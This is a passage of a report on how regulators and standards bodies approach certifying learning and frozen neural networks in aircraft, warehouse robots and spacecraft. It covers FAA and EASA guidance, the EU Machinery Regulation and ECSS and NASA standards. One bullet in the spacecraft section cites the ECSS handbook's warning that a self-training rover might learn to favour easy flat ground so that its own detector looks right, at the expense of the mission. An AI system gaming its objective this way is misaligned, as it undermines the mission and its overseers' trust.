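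These problems also affect frozen networks, but learning in flight adds others, even when the learning rule is short and easy to trace. Jacklin grouped the guidance in DO-178B into 25 topics and judged six harder for adaptive controllers. These included defining requirements and preparing test cases, but not writing or tracing the code. DO-178B also gave no measure of whether a developer's plans were adequate, so the developer and the FAA would have had to judge that without any earlier approval of an adaptive controller as a guide.

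Wilkinson and colleagues explain that adaptive controllers are difficult to test because a learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a limited range, and because the right output for a test depends on what the controller has already learned. For example, if an F-15 network has been compensating for a frozen stabilator for ten minutes, its correct command may differ from the one it should have given at the start. The tester may not know either command in advance.

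Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that software assurance alone cannot make adaptive systems safe. They propose five safety objectives for the whole system, based on an example flight controller. The F-15 programme had already used measures that address each of them:

| Objective | Corresponding measure on the F-15 |
|---|---|
| Show during development that learning is stable and settles down | A proof that errors and weights stay within bounds |
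| Keep it stable in operation | Limits on the weights and the floating limiter |
| Let the adaptive controller act only when appropriate | Automatic return to conventional control outside set flight limits |
| Prevent dangerous jolts when it switches on or off | Limits on acceleration and piloted tests of disconnection |
| Prevent it from learning from noise | A "dead zone" in which the networks ignored small errors |

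Bosworth lists dead zones and weight limits among the features of the F-15's learning rule, but having these features does not mean that the F-15 would have qualified for civil use. Wilkinson and colleagues ran out of resources before they finished comparing their example with DO-178C. They also report that nobody knew how to divide the possible learned states into groups that testers could cover, or how to measure whether the tests had covered enough of the states.

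Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied a wider range of adaptive and intelligent algorithms for NASA in 2015 and identified certification gaps for each approach. NASA's later advice to the FAA concentrates on a narrower problem. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, consider mainly networks that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The evidence they recommend includes:

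- requirements that describe the component's purpose, safety limits and operating conditions
- data that represent those conditions accurately and completely
- tests of whether the network copes with new, disturbed and unexpected inputs
- performance results from during training, after training and after conversion into flight software

They do not say how much evidence is enough for each assurance level.

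### The FAA starts with frozen networks

US regulations do not prohibit a network from learning in flight. They generally require a system to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses. In its roadmap, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen networks, which it calls learned AI, although developers will need new ways to show compliance.

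The FAA is less confident about learning AI, which changes in operation. Such a system might gradually perform worse than it did at approval, or it might learn from data that are wrong or apply only to unusual circumstances. Its developer would therefore have to provide assurance for the learning process as well as the original network. The FAA suggests this may require new regulations, with continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

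The FAA calls work on assuring learning AI, which keeps changing during operation, a lower priority. In 2024 it thought regulators might agree in three to five years on methods for highly critical learned AI, which is fixed after training, but it expected research on assuring learning AI to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. None of the milestones in its roadmap concerns learning AI specifically.

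For frozen networks, the FAA wants to gain experience with less critical functions first. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace companies, describe a trial with Collins Aerospace, which used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes, replacing a much slower calculation. The function was at level D, and the pilot could ignore its advice. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. Although the network was only part of a larger system, the FAA did not relax the requirements.

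The FAA, which is also studying run-time assurance, asks in its roadmap why designers would keep a secondary system only as a backup if they can guarantee that system's safety. One answer comes from the F-15, for which conventional control was a safe fallback when the aircraft was intact, but adaptation could improve handling when it was damaged. The case for a learning controller therefore needs evidence that the controller improves on the backup and that the backup is safe.

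The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026 on work done between 2021 and 2024, assesses run-time assurance and other ways to manage risk. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI and concludes that safety-critical uses still require significant advances in both.

A second FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), explores how developers might argue that an AI-assisted system meets the highest assurance level. It uses the "overarching properties", an alternative to following a prescribed development process. The developer argues that the system's intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else the system does has no unacceptable effect on safety. The FAA considers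 the last property the hardest to establish for AI. Learning in service would make it harder still, because the system could acquire new unintended behaviour after approval.

### Europe's guidance and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written general guidance before approving its first applications. The main requirement is "learning assurance", which means developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the training process and that the network performs well on new data. The guidance currently covers AI that assists people or works alongside them. EASA plans to address more autonomous systems later.

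According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only supervised networks trained before deployment, and not at levels A or B. The guidance separates training from operation, so the approved aircraft carries a fixed model under version control. A change to the processor or supporting software requires an analysis of which evidence the developer must renew, even if the weights stay the same.

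EASA is turning its guidance into rules through RMT.0742, a project that the EU's AI Act requires. In the meantime, it can set special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

European and US regulators both need an industry standard that explains how to comply. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing one, called ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described a draft that covers only non-adaptive, supervised models at level C or below. Developers cannot use the standard for functions that a hazard assessment assigns to level A or B.

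SAE International and EUROCAE say that excluding online learning limits risk while the technology is new. They treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. This works for a frozen model, but a model that keeps learning could stop meeting its requirements hours after passing its assessment.

The standard, ED-324, is late. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE and EUROCAE then aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. EASA had already worried that the standard might not be ready in time for its rulemaking.

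A second edition will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in this area by the end of June 2027. Covering reinforcement learning would not necessarily extend the standard to in-service learning, because developers can train a policy this way in a simulator and freeze it before flight. None of the working group's listed documents is specifically about models that learn in service.

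The FAA is concerned instead that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. It wants measurements of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data. This approach might suit frequent updates better, since a maker could automate many of the measurements and repeat them for each version. The FAA would still have to decide whether the results were good enough.

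### What freezing gives up

Freezing makes a network much easier to assess and to investigate after an accident. The Air Current, an aviation news service, explains in its glossary that a frozen model on suitable hardware can be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Investigators can then reproduce its decisions. Every aircraft in a fleet can also run the same version, so the maker can correct a fault found on one aircraft across the whole fleet. The maker can still improve the network between flights if it renews the evidence before each release.

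Freezing also keeps responsibility clear. The FAA holds the designer and maintainer accountable for an AI system and objects to treating the system itself as responsible. A designer can more easily accept responsibility for behaviour it tested than for behaviour that emerged on one aircraft after months of learning.

The main argument against freezing is that an aircraft may suffer damage its designers did not anticipate. In the presentation *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin (2006) argues that pilots critically need adaptive control to keep a damaged aircraft manageable. Gain scheduling works when engineers can list the flight conditions beforehand, but damage can take infinitely many forms, as his later paper explains. Engineers could train a network on many simulated examples before freezing it, and the aircraft could still suffer damage unlike any of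 them.

European guidance makes this harder to resolve because learning assurance depends on defining the conditions in which the AI will operate (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). A developer can include a jammed stabilator in that definition but can't specify every way a collision might tear a wing.

An adaptive controller also creates risks for undamaged aircraft, and almost all flights are made in undamaged aircraft. Suppose that damage that a conventional controller can't handle occurs once in 100 million flight hours, and that an adaptive controller would save half of those aircraft, preventing one crash every 200 million hours. If the same controller caused an undamaged aircraft to crash once every 10 million hours, it would cause 20 crashes for each one it prevented. To show by testing alone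 that the controller prevents more crashes than it causes, even at 95% confidence, the maker would need about 600 million flight hours without a crash caused by the controller.

Engineers could reduce this risk by switching on the adaptive controller only after damage, but they would then need a reliable way to detect damage. A false alarm could switch on the learning controller in a healthy aircraft, while a missed detection would leave a damaged aircraft without it. Rushby's doubts about certifying an automatic switch apply here, although his 2009 paper on safety cases suggested that monitors derived from the safety case might provide a certifiable way to enter an adaptive mode.

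Wilkinson and colleagues propose keeping each learned parameter within a verified range and using a fallback if any parameter leaves it. But the correction needed after an unusual failure might lie outside that range.

Small drones are probably the best place to test such a controller. The FAA says level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems whose failure could cause loss of control, because the public accepts more risk from these aircraft than from passenger flights. ASTM F3269 already provides a run-time assurance framework for containing an unverified controller. A drone over empty land could also use an emergency landing as its fallback, so a wrong adaptation would have much less serious consequences than on an airliner.

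## How do robot standards and machinery law treat self-changing software?

In Europe, the maker of a ground robot can often assess its own machine, whereas an airliner needs an authority's approval before it enters service. From January 2027, EU law will require an outside assessor for safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the law does not define. Engineering standards for robots contain little about learning.

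A wheeled warehouse robot can serve as the example. It carries shelves at up to 1.5 metres per second through aisles where people work.

### From a hazard to a required reliability

Approval starts with a risk assessment. The maker describes what the robot is for and how people might misuse it, lists the hazards, and estimates how likely and serious each injury would be. It then removes the hazards it can. Rounded corners reduce cuts, but a heavy shelf can still crush someone, so the maker adds a safety function that stops the robot when a person comes near.

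ISO 13849, a widely used standard for safety-related machine controls, helps engineers decide how reliable that function must be. It has five performance levels, from PL a (the least demanding) to PL e. Engineers find the required level by answering three questions:

| Worst likely injury | Exposure to the hazard | People can usually avoid it | People can hardly avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or brief | PL a | PL b |
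| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious or fatal | Rare or brief | PL c | PL d |
| Serious or fatal | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

The warehouse robot could seriously injure someone, and people work near it all day, but they can usually step aside. Its stop function therefore needs performance level d (PL d). ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires the same level for the system that detects people.

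PL d has the same failure-rate band as SIL 2. A typical PL d design also has two channels, so that one broken part cannot disable the stop. The second channel helps much less against a learned mistake. If both channels run the same network and that network fails to recognise a crouching person, the robot will drive on even though no part has broken.

Other standards apply this method to particular robots. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms in one part and complete installations in another, because an arm that is safe when carrying a cardboard box may be dangerous when carrying a knife. The revision is more explicit about which safety functions an arm needs and how reliable each must be. ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots and treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard. A maker can reduce this hazard by limiting the situations in which the robot decides for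 itself, or by checking its decisions with a second kind of sensor.

### What a software change sets off

These standards allow changes to safety software, but they assume that people make them. Under IEC 61508, a change begins with an authorised request. Engineers analyse which parts of the system the change affects, return to the earliest development stage it affects, and repeat the later stages. At SIL 2, the standard highly recommends verifying the changed module and any others it affects, and rerunning earlier tests. It recommends revalidating the complete system at SIL 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3.

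A changed module in conventional software might have 40 lines. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the changed module is the whole network, and engineers cannot use the impact analysis to pick out a small part for testing. If the robot learns on board, nobody has requested or approved the change.

ISO 13849 also requires engineers to analyse and re-verify software changes. It has separate rules for safety settings, such as the distance at which a scanner triggers the stop. The maker must protect these settings from unauthorised changes and check that each value is within its permitted range. A technician can check a distance in metres this way, but nobody can normally state a permitted range for one of the thousands of weights in a neural network. A certified parameter region would supply such ranges, but ISO 13849 has no procedure for using one.

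ISO 10218 similarly calls for protecting a robot arm's safety settings and providing a way to identify the current configuration, such as a checksum (a short code calculated from the settings). A nightly update to the neural network that controls the arm's stop would change this code each time.

In a table of design techniques, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" from SIL 2 upwards. This is the closest the standard comes to mentioning learning. Both techniques are ways for a system to keep working after a fault, so neither entry directly covers a network that learns to recognise people. A maker may still use a technique the standard advises against if it justifies the choice and the assessor agrees. None of these standards explains how to approve a safety function that keeps learning after delivery.

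### Sorting AI by its role in safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, begins to fill this gap. It sorts AI by how it is used:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | A network that detects people and stops the robot |
| B | A tool for developing a safety function | A program that helps engineers write the stop's code |
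| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it | A route planner that determines how often the robot meets people |
| D | Separated from the safety function, with no effect on it | A program that forecasts stock levels |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to achieve them. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. The amount of evidence needed depends on both the class and the usage level. For example, an opaque network may be acceptable as a route planner but not as the only means of stopping the robot.

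For networks inside a safety function, the report describes arrangements much like run-time assurance. Learning in service makes Class II harder to justify, because tests before delivery cover only the original weights.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. In 2025 it was still a three-part draft covering requirements, guidance and worked examples.

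ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for humanoids and other industrial robots that must actively balance, was also at an early stage in 2025. These robots need their own standard because they can fall over if a safety function cuts their power. A fixed safeguard on a wheeled robot can stop the motors, but one on a humanoid may have to keep a complicated balance controller running until the robot has sat down. If that controller learns, the safeguard also depends on learning.

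### When an outside body must assess the robot

Unlike standards, which are voluntary, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is legally binding. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gave that date in October 2026. Machines already on the market under the old directive can stay there.

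The maker must show that its product meets the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation. How it does so depends on whether the product is listed in Annex I:

- If the product is not listed, the maker carries out the assessment itself.
- If it is in Part B, the maker can do this only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. These are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised for the purpose.
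- If it is in Part A, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments.

Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such a system built in, but the notified body assesses only that system. A robot maker that buys a component that a notified body has already assessed does not need to have it assessed again.

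In the law's introductory notes, called recitals, the European Union explains that these systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to other devices, all of which could make harm more likely or more serious. The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B if, for example, good standards become available and risk assessment becomes more certain.

One way to comply is type examination, in which the notified body studies the design and tests a specimen. The resulting certificate lasts at most five years. The maker must report later modifications that may affect compliance, and each needs additional approval. This could work for a model retrained twice a year, but a robot that learns every night might need 365 approvals a year.

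### Does a frozen model evolve by itself?

Most neural networks in machines are trained before delivery and then stay fixed. The meaning of "self-evolving" determines whether a notified body must assess the safety functions that use them.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading, in which the law covers any system with the capacity to adapt, whenever the learning happened. A frozen network would count because its behaviour came from training. Intertek cites no authority for this reading, and it sells assessments that more makers would need if the reading were correct. But the reasons in the recitals support it to some extent, since a frozen network is just as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, also refers simply to AI modules that use "learning techniques"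 to ensure safety functions.

On a narrow reading, only software that learns in service counts as "self-evolving". The plain wording supports this reading, because a frozen model does not evolve, let alone by itself. If the term covered every trained network, it would add nothing to the phrase "using machine learning approaches".

Another recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network may meet the first half of that description, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because its behaviour was determined by training rather than by a programmer. Supporters of either the narrow or the broad reading can therefore cite this recital. The narrow reading fits the wording of Annex I better, but a maker that relies on it risks learning later that its robot needed an outside assessment.

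The choice between the two readings matters most for systems that a maker builds into its own robot. Suppose the warehouse robot has a frozen camera network that detects people. A notified body must assess it under the broad reading, but under the narrow reading the robot appears to be unlisted, so the maker can assess everything itself.

If another company sells the same detector separately, the detector falls under Part B even on the narrow reading, because Part B lists protective devices that detect people. The seller then needs harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement, or a notified body. As of April 2026, the Commission had not yet published its first decision recognising standards under the new law, according to draft minutes of its Machinery Expert Group (2026). Without a recognised standard suitable for learned detectors, the seller would need a notified body on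 either reading.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation may settle the question, though even the final version would not bind a court. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that draft chapters on Annex III are available but could still change.

### What the control system must and must not do

Annex III applies to every machine the law covers, whoever assesses it. Its duties for self-evolving control systems also reach beyond safety functions, so they can apply to a navigation network that learns. Such a control system must meet three requirements:

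- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

A fixed map boundary and a speed limiter could satisfy the first requirement for the warehouse robot, whatever route the network generates. A certified parameter region could conflict with the third requirement if it blocks a necessary correction, so the maker would need a way to replace the region quickly.

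The Machinery Regulation also requires all control systems to prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. It therefore permits learning only if the maker can keep it harmless. For a person detector that keeps learning, the maker must show before delivery that no version it might learn would miss people dangerously often.

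The rule contains no acceptable failure rate, and taken literally it may be impossible to meet with a camera network. When current technology cannot fully achieve an objective, Annex III requires the maker to get as close as possible. It gives no figure for how close is enough, so an assessor will have to decide.

The risk assessment must also cover hazards the maker can foresee from how the machine is intended to evolve and from software updates the maker already plans. For example, if the maker expects the robot to learn shorter routes, it must consider before sale what happens when those routes pass a busy doorway.

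Robots must also keep a log of safety software versions uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload. With nightly uploads, the log would hold about 1,800 versions. Weights that a robot learns on board are not obviously "uploaded", so this rule may not cover them. The machine must still collect evidence of any modification to its software.

### When a change creates a new manufacturer

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must assess it again, except for private individuals who modify machines for their own use. A modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

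1. Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine is on the market or in use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or additional measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a warehouse owner retrains a robot's navigation network so that the robot can carry taller shelves. If the robot then needs stabilisers to avoid tipping over, and its maker had not planned for the change, the owner has made a substantial modification.

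The definition of substantial modification does not fit learning robots well. If the maker planned for the robot to learn, the resulting changes may not count as substantial, however dangerous they are. If the owner retrains a person detector and it begins to miss crouching people, restoring the old weights may fix the problem without adding a guard or protective device, so the fourth condition does not seem to be met. Article 18 also concerns a person or company that carries out the modification, and a robot that changes its own weights is neither.

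A dangerous robot is still illegal despite these gaps, and a manufacturer that has reason to believe its machine no longer complies must correct, withdraw or recall it. But this duty begins only when someone notices the problem, whereas a new assessment would take place before the modified machine went into use.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, including safety components in certain products. These requirements cover matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Both this law and the Machinery Regulation were originally due to apply to machinery.

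The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 by moving machinery to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements no longer apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those recognised under the AI Act.

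The change is meant to simplify compliance. The two laws might overlap, and according to the recitals, machinery's "specific nature" justifies dealing with AI in the sector's own law. A robot maker could then follow one set of requirements and prepare one risk assessment. The level of protection, according to the recitals, would be consistent with the AI Act.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation object that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the Act's safeguards, and that standards cannot create protections missing from the law. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, training data or AI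 was at fault.

Their concern about the transfer is reasonable, because the Commission has yet to work out the details. Their description of a two-year gap is less persuasive, because the same omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028, and machinery would not have had to follow them before then. Those rules were originally due by August 2027, so workers lose time mainly because of the postponement.

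From January 2027, Annex III will require records of the forklift AI's safety-related decisions if the AI counts as "self-evolving". Under the narrow reading, a frozen model does not count, so this duty would not apply. The law provides for these records only so that authorities can check compliance, and it gives the driver or a safety representative no right to see them.

Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component". The European Union now ties a safety function to the system's intended purpose, as its provider defines it, and the recitals exclude AI meant only for convenience or better performance. However, a component still counts if its failure would endanger people, so a maker cannot avoid the rules by calling an emergency brake a convenience feature.

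### One warehouse robot, three designs

The outcome for the warehouse robot depends largely on which part of it learns:

| Design | Who assesses the first version | What happens when the network changes |
|---|---|---|
| A network learns routes, and a fixed laser scanner triggers the stop | The maker | The maker checks that the change stays within its original risk assessment |
| A frozen camera network, built in by the robot's maker, triggers the stop | A notified body on the broad reading, the maker on the narrow one | The same party deals with each retrained version that may affect compliance |
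| A camera network that learns in service triggers the stop | A notified body | The notified body must approve changes that may affect compliance, possibly every night |

In the first design, the navigation network performs no safety function, so Part A does not apply. The scanner is a protective device under Part B, but the robot maker can buy one that the supplier has already had assessed. The network can then learn a new route every night without a new outside assessment.

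This works only if learning cannot weaken the stop. The scanner's trigger distance is safe only up to a certain speed, so the speed limit must be a fixed safety function too. New routes may also bring the robot close to people more often, so TR 5469 would place this network at level C rather than D.

In the third design, the robot might learn to recognise people in new work clothes, or forget how to recognise someone kneeling. Both changes affect the function that protects people, and the maker must stop a harmful change before it affects the motors. Most of the proofs described earlier don't work for camera images, and a night's driving provides far too little evidence for PL d. A maker would probably freeze the detector and send retrained versions to the notified body a few times a year.

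The rules therefore give makers a strong reason to choose the laser scanner, but it usually measures in a single horizontal plane near the floor and can miss a person leaning into the robot's path from above. A camera network might detect that person. The maker could add one only to slow the robot earlier and still use the scanner to stop it. But if the risk assessment relies on the cameras to protect people the scanner cannot detect, the cameras also perform a safety function, and the rules for the second or third design apply to them.

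## How is adaptive software approved for spacecraft?

The agency or company that pays for a space mission usually decides whether to accept the spacecraft's onboard software. No authority certifies that software the way aviation authorities certify an airliner's. The customer could accept software that learns in flight, but European guidance recommends retraining all but fairly simple models on the ground. Three prominent AI demonstrations in 2025 used networks trained on Earth.

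### Who approves what

Launch and re-entry licences protect the public. In the US, the FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries, and generally allows no more than one expected public casualty per 10,000 launches. A learning controller would matter for that licence if it could steer a rocket off course, but not if it ran on a probe orbiting Mars, where its failure could hardly hurt anyone on Earth.

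The probe's software falls under mission assurance, the work of showing that a mission is likely to succeed. In Europe, the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry write the rules as common standards through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). ECSS-E-ST-40 covers software engineering from requirements to operations and maintenance. It applies to spacecraft, launchers and ground systems (ECSS, 2025). A companion standard, ECSS-Q-ST-80, covers the evidence that the software can be trusted.

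Under the companion standard (ECSS, 2025), every level of a project has a customer and a supplier. For example, ESA may be the customer of the company that builds a spacecraft, and that company may be the customer of another that writes the steering software. Each supplier has to show its customer that it has met the requirements. The customer and supplier can also tailor the standard by selecting and adjusting requirements to suit the project.

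NASA sets its software engineering requirements in NPR 7150.2 and its software assurance and safety requirements in NASA-STD-8739.8. Individual centres and projects can add to these agency-wide requirements (NASA, 2024). Under an earlier edition of the rules, disagreements about how critical a piece of software was went through separate engineering and safety authorities, and NASA's Chief Engineer made the final decision.

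This system allows more experimentation than aviation does because a customer can risk its own satellite on an unusual controller, while an aviation authority must protect passengers who never agreed to the experiment. The drawback is that the organisation judging the evidence often also wants the mission to launch on time.

### How criticality sets the evidence

NASA's *Classification and Safety-Criticality* describes two independent ways of classifying software. The first is an engineering class based on what the software does and how important the system is. Class A covers spacecraft that carry people, Class B covers uncrewed spacecraft, and lower classes cover mission support, research and office software. The second is whether the software is safety-critical, for example because it could cause a hazard or controls one. A learning controller and the monitor that restrains it could therefore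 both be safety-critical.

NASA uses the two classifications together to set the minimum requirements for a project. Class A software has to meet all the project requirements in NPR 7150.2, while Class E software has to meet far fewer. The current edition (NASA, 2022) also requires full test coverage of safety-critical code, including evidence that each condition in a decision can affect the result. As in aviation, test coverage reveals little about a neural network.

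ECSS uses four criticality categories, from A to D. The category depends on the worst effect of a failure and on whether anything else could prevent that effect. Such a backup, which ECSS calls a compensating provision, can be hardware, other software or a procedure that people carry out.

| Worst effect of a failure | Category without a backup | Category with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
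| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | D | D |

If a robotic lander uses a neural network to estimate its height, and a wrong estimate could destroy the lander, the network belongs in category B. If a conventional program can take over estimating the height, the network drops to category C, but the conventional program must meet the category B requirements. The reasoning in ASTM F3269, which covers aircraft, is similar.

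The category determines how much work the supplier must do. For categories A and B, ECSS expects independent verification where the risks justify the cost. Category C software does not need independent verification, but it needs regression tests when the underlying processor's behavior changes. Category D software needs neither, and its supplier can skip formal unit tests. A supplier cannot lower a network's category just by adding a label. If a fault in the network could spread to more critical software, for instance through shared memory, both belong in the higher category.

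### New weights are new software

ECSS defines software as instructions and data that run on a processing unit, and gives the configuration data of a neural network as an example. Under this definition, changing a network's weights changes the software, even if the code stays the same.

Existing practice works well for a frozen network. Each delivery must carry a version number and a value, such as a checksum, that lets the customer confirm the files are intact. The supplier must also be able to recreate any reference version from backups. A network that learned in orbit would soon stop matching its version number and checksum. The only copy of the current weights might be on the spacecraft, so engineers would have to download it before they could reproduce a fault on the ground.

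NASA's NPR 7150.2 deals with uploads more directly, requiring acceptance tests for any data, rules or code sent to a system that affect how its software behaves. New weights sent from Earth clearly qualify. Weights that a spacecraft learns for itself have much the same effect, but nobody uploads them, so the requirement sets no obvious point for testing them.

### Europe's handbook for machine learning

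ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024) gives the most detailed European advice on these problems, but its guidelines are not binding. Its working group concluded that the existing quality requirements suit deterministic control programs and cannot by themselves show that a learned function is fit for critical use. The group therefore advises projects to follow the ordinary software standards as far as possible and to add evidence about the training data, the model and the whole system.

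The handbook does not cover category A, so it applies to a learned function that could kill someone only if a backup brings the function down to category B. The group advises against using machine learning (ML) for that backup: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". For category B, it also suggests running the network and its safeguards on hardware that shares as little as possible, so that one power failure doesn't stop both.

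Some of the tests it lists are weaker than they sound. One measures the share of a network's units that become active during testing. In the speed example from earlier sections, with w = 3.2, a single test at d = 0.15 activates both units, which is full coverage, and gives a speed of 0.43, below the limit of 0.5. But the same network exceeds the limit at d = 0.2.

The handbook calls in-service learning "online learning". It leaves onboard training outside its scope because the working group thought spacecraft unlikely to use it soon. The group still gives several reasons for caution:

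- Supervised learning needs correct labels, and a distant spacecraft may have nobody to supply them.
- A broken sensor could teach the network something false.
- Training needs computing equipment that a spacecraft may not have.
- Engineers would have to download large amounts of data to check that the network had kept its old abilities.
- The system might favour actions that improve its own predictions at the expense of the mission. A rover that trained its own hazard detector, for example, might learn to stay on flat ground where the detector was usually right.

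For all but fairly simple models, the group recommends sending data to Earth, even in reduced form, and retraining there. It suggests that designers of a system that retrains itself onboard consider what safeguards would keep its performance within safe limits, but it doesn't describe how to prove that those safeguards are sufficient.

### Monitoring and uploading a frozen network

Even a frozen network needs monitoring, because the spacecraft around it changes. If a thruster fails, a network trained to steer with all the thrusters may no longer give the right commands. If a camera sensor wears out, its images may become darker than any in the training data. Repair crews can't reach most spacecraft, so the network may have to work with the damage for years.

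As with aircraft, such damage is the best argument for adaptation. But engineers can often diagnose the damage from Earth, retrain the network and upload it. Onboard learning has a clearer advantage when the spacecraft needs the correction before its next useful contact with Earth.

Onboard storage and transmission to the ground are both limited, so ECSS advises engineers to choose a few informative measurements before launch. These could include the range of inputs, the number of invalid outputs, and how close the outputs come to the safeguards' limits. Engineers should also keep the original network and earlier stable versions, in case they need to investigate a strange result or revert to one of them.

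The handbook recommends a secure way to upload new parameters and warns against replacing the old network all at once. It describes three alternatives from ordinary software practice:

- **Shadow deployment.** Both networks run, but only the old one affects the spacecraft. Engineers compare their outputs.
- **Canary deployment.** The new network handles a small share of cases, and engineers increase the share if it performs well.
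- **Blue-green deployment.** A router sends each kind of input to whichever network handles it better.

A satellite that photographs the Earth thousands of times a month could use any of these methods. A lander lands only once, so it cannot try a new network on a small share of its landings. It could run the network in shadow during the descent, but the comparison would arrive too late to help that mission. Like recorded tests, shadow deployment also cannot show what would have happened if the new network had been steering.

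### Too few spacecraft to learn from

Makers of cars and warehouse robots can collect experience from thousands of copies, but many space missions involve a single spacecraft. If its software runs unchanged for ten years without a dangerous failure, the record covers 87,600 hours. By the failure-free formula from the section on test experience, this supports a rate of no more than about one dangerous failure every 29,000 hours, or 3.3 years, at 95% confidence. The evidence would also be complete only when the mission was ending.

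One successful landing is even weaker evidence, because at the same confidence level it is consistent with a failure probability as high as 95%.

Engineers therefore depend heavily on simulations. In a detailed simulation, the real flight software runs on an imitation of the spacecraft's processor, while another program calculates the positions of the Sun and Moon and the forces on the spacecraft. ECSS notes that the remaining differences from reality are usually small but hard to measure. Laboratory data from real equipment can help, but it takes time to collect, and a laboratory may not reproduce the temperatures or lighting of space.

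### Radiation can change a frozen network

A particle of radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Engineers call this a single-event upset. So a network's weights can change in space even when the network isn't learning.

Suppose the speed network stores its weight w = 2 as a standard 32-bit number. If the last bit flips, w changes by about 0.0000002, too little to notice. The exponent sets the number's scale, so if its lowest bit flips, w becomes 4. The highest speed for distances up to 0.2 then rises from 0.3 to 0.7, above the limit of 0.5.

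The ECSS working group recommends deliberately flipping bits during testing to measure how much the network's performance drops. Possible protections include running several copies of the network, or several different networks, and voting on their outputs. If the network is frozen, the spacecraft can also check its weights against a stored checksum and reload a clean copy if they don't match.

Learning makes that last protection harder to use because training changes the weights legitimately. The spacecraft has to calculate a new checksum after every update, and a bit that flips during the update may become part of the approved copy. A certified parameter region would catch some flips. In the earlier example, w = 4 would fail the check because it exceeds the limit of 2.5. However, a flip in the highest exponent bit would change w from 2 to 0, which is within the certified range of 0 to 2.5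 but would leave the robot unable to drive forward.

### When safe mode is safe

Spacecraft have a fallback that aircraft lack, called safe mode. In this mode, a spacecraft typically switches off everything it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its radio working and waits for commands. The software for this is simple and does not have to involve a learned controller.

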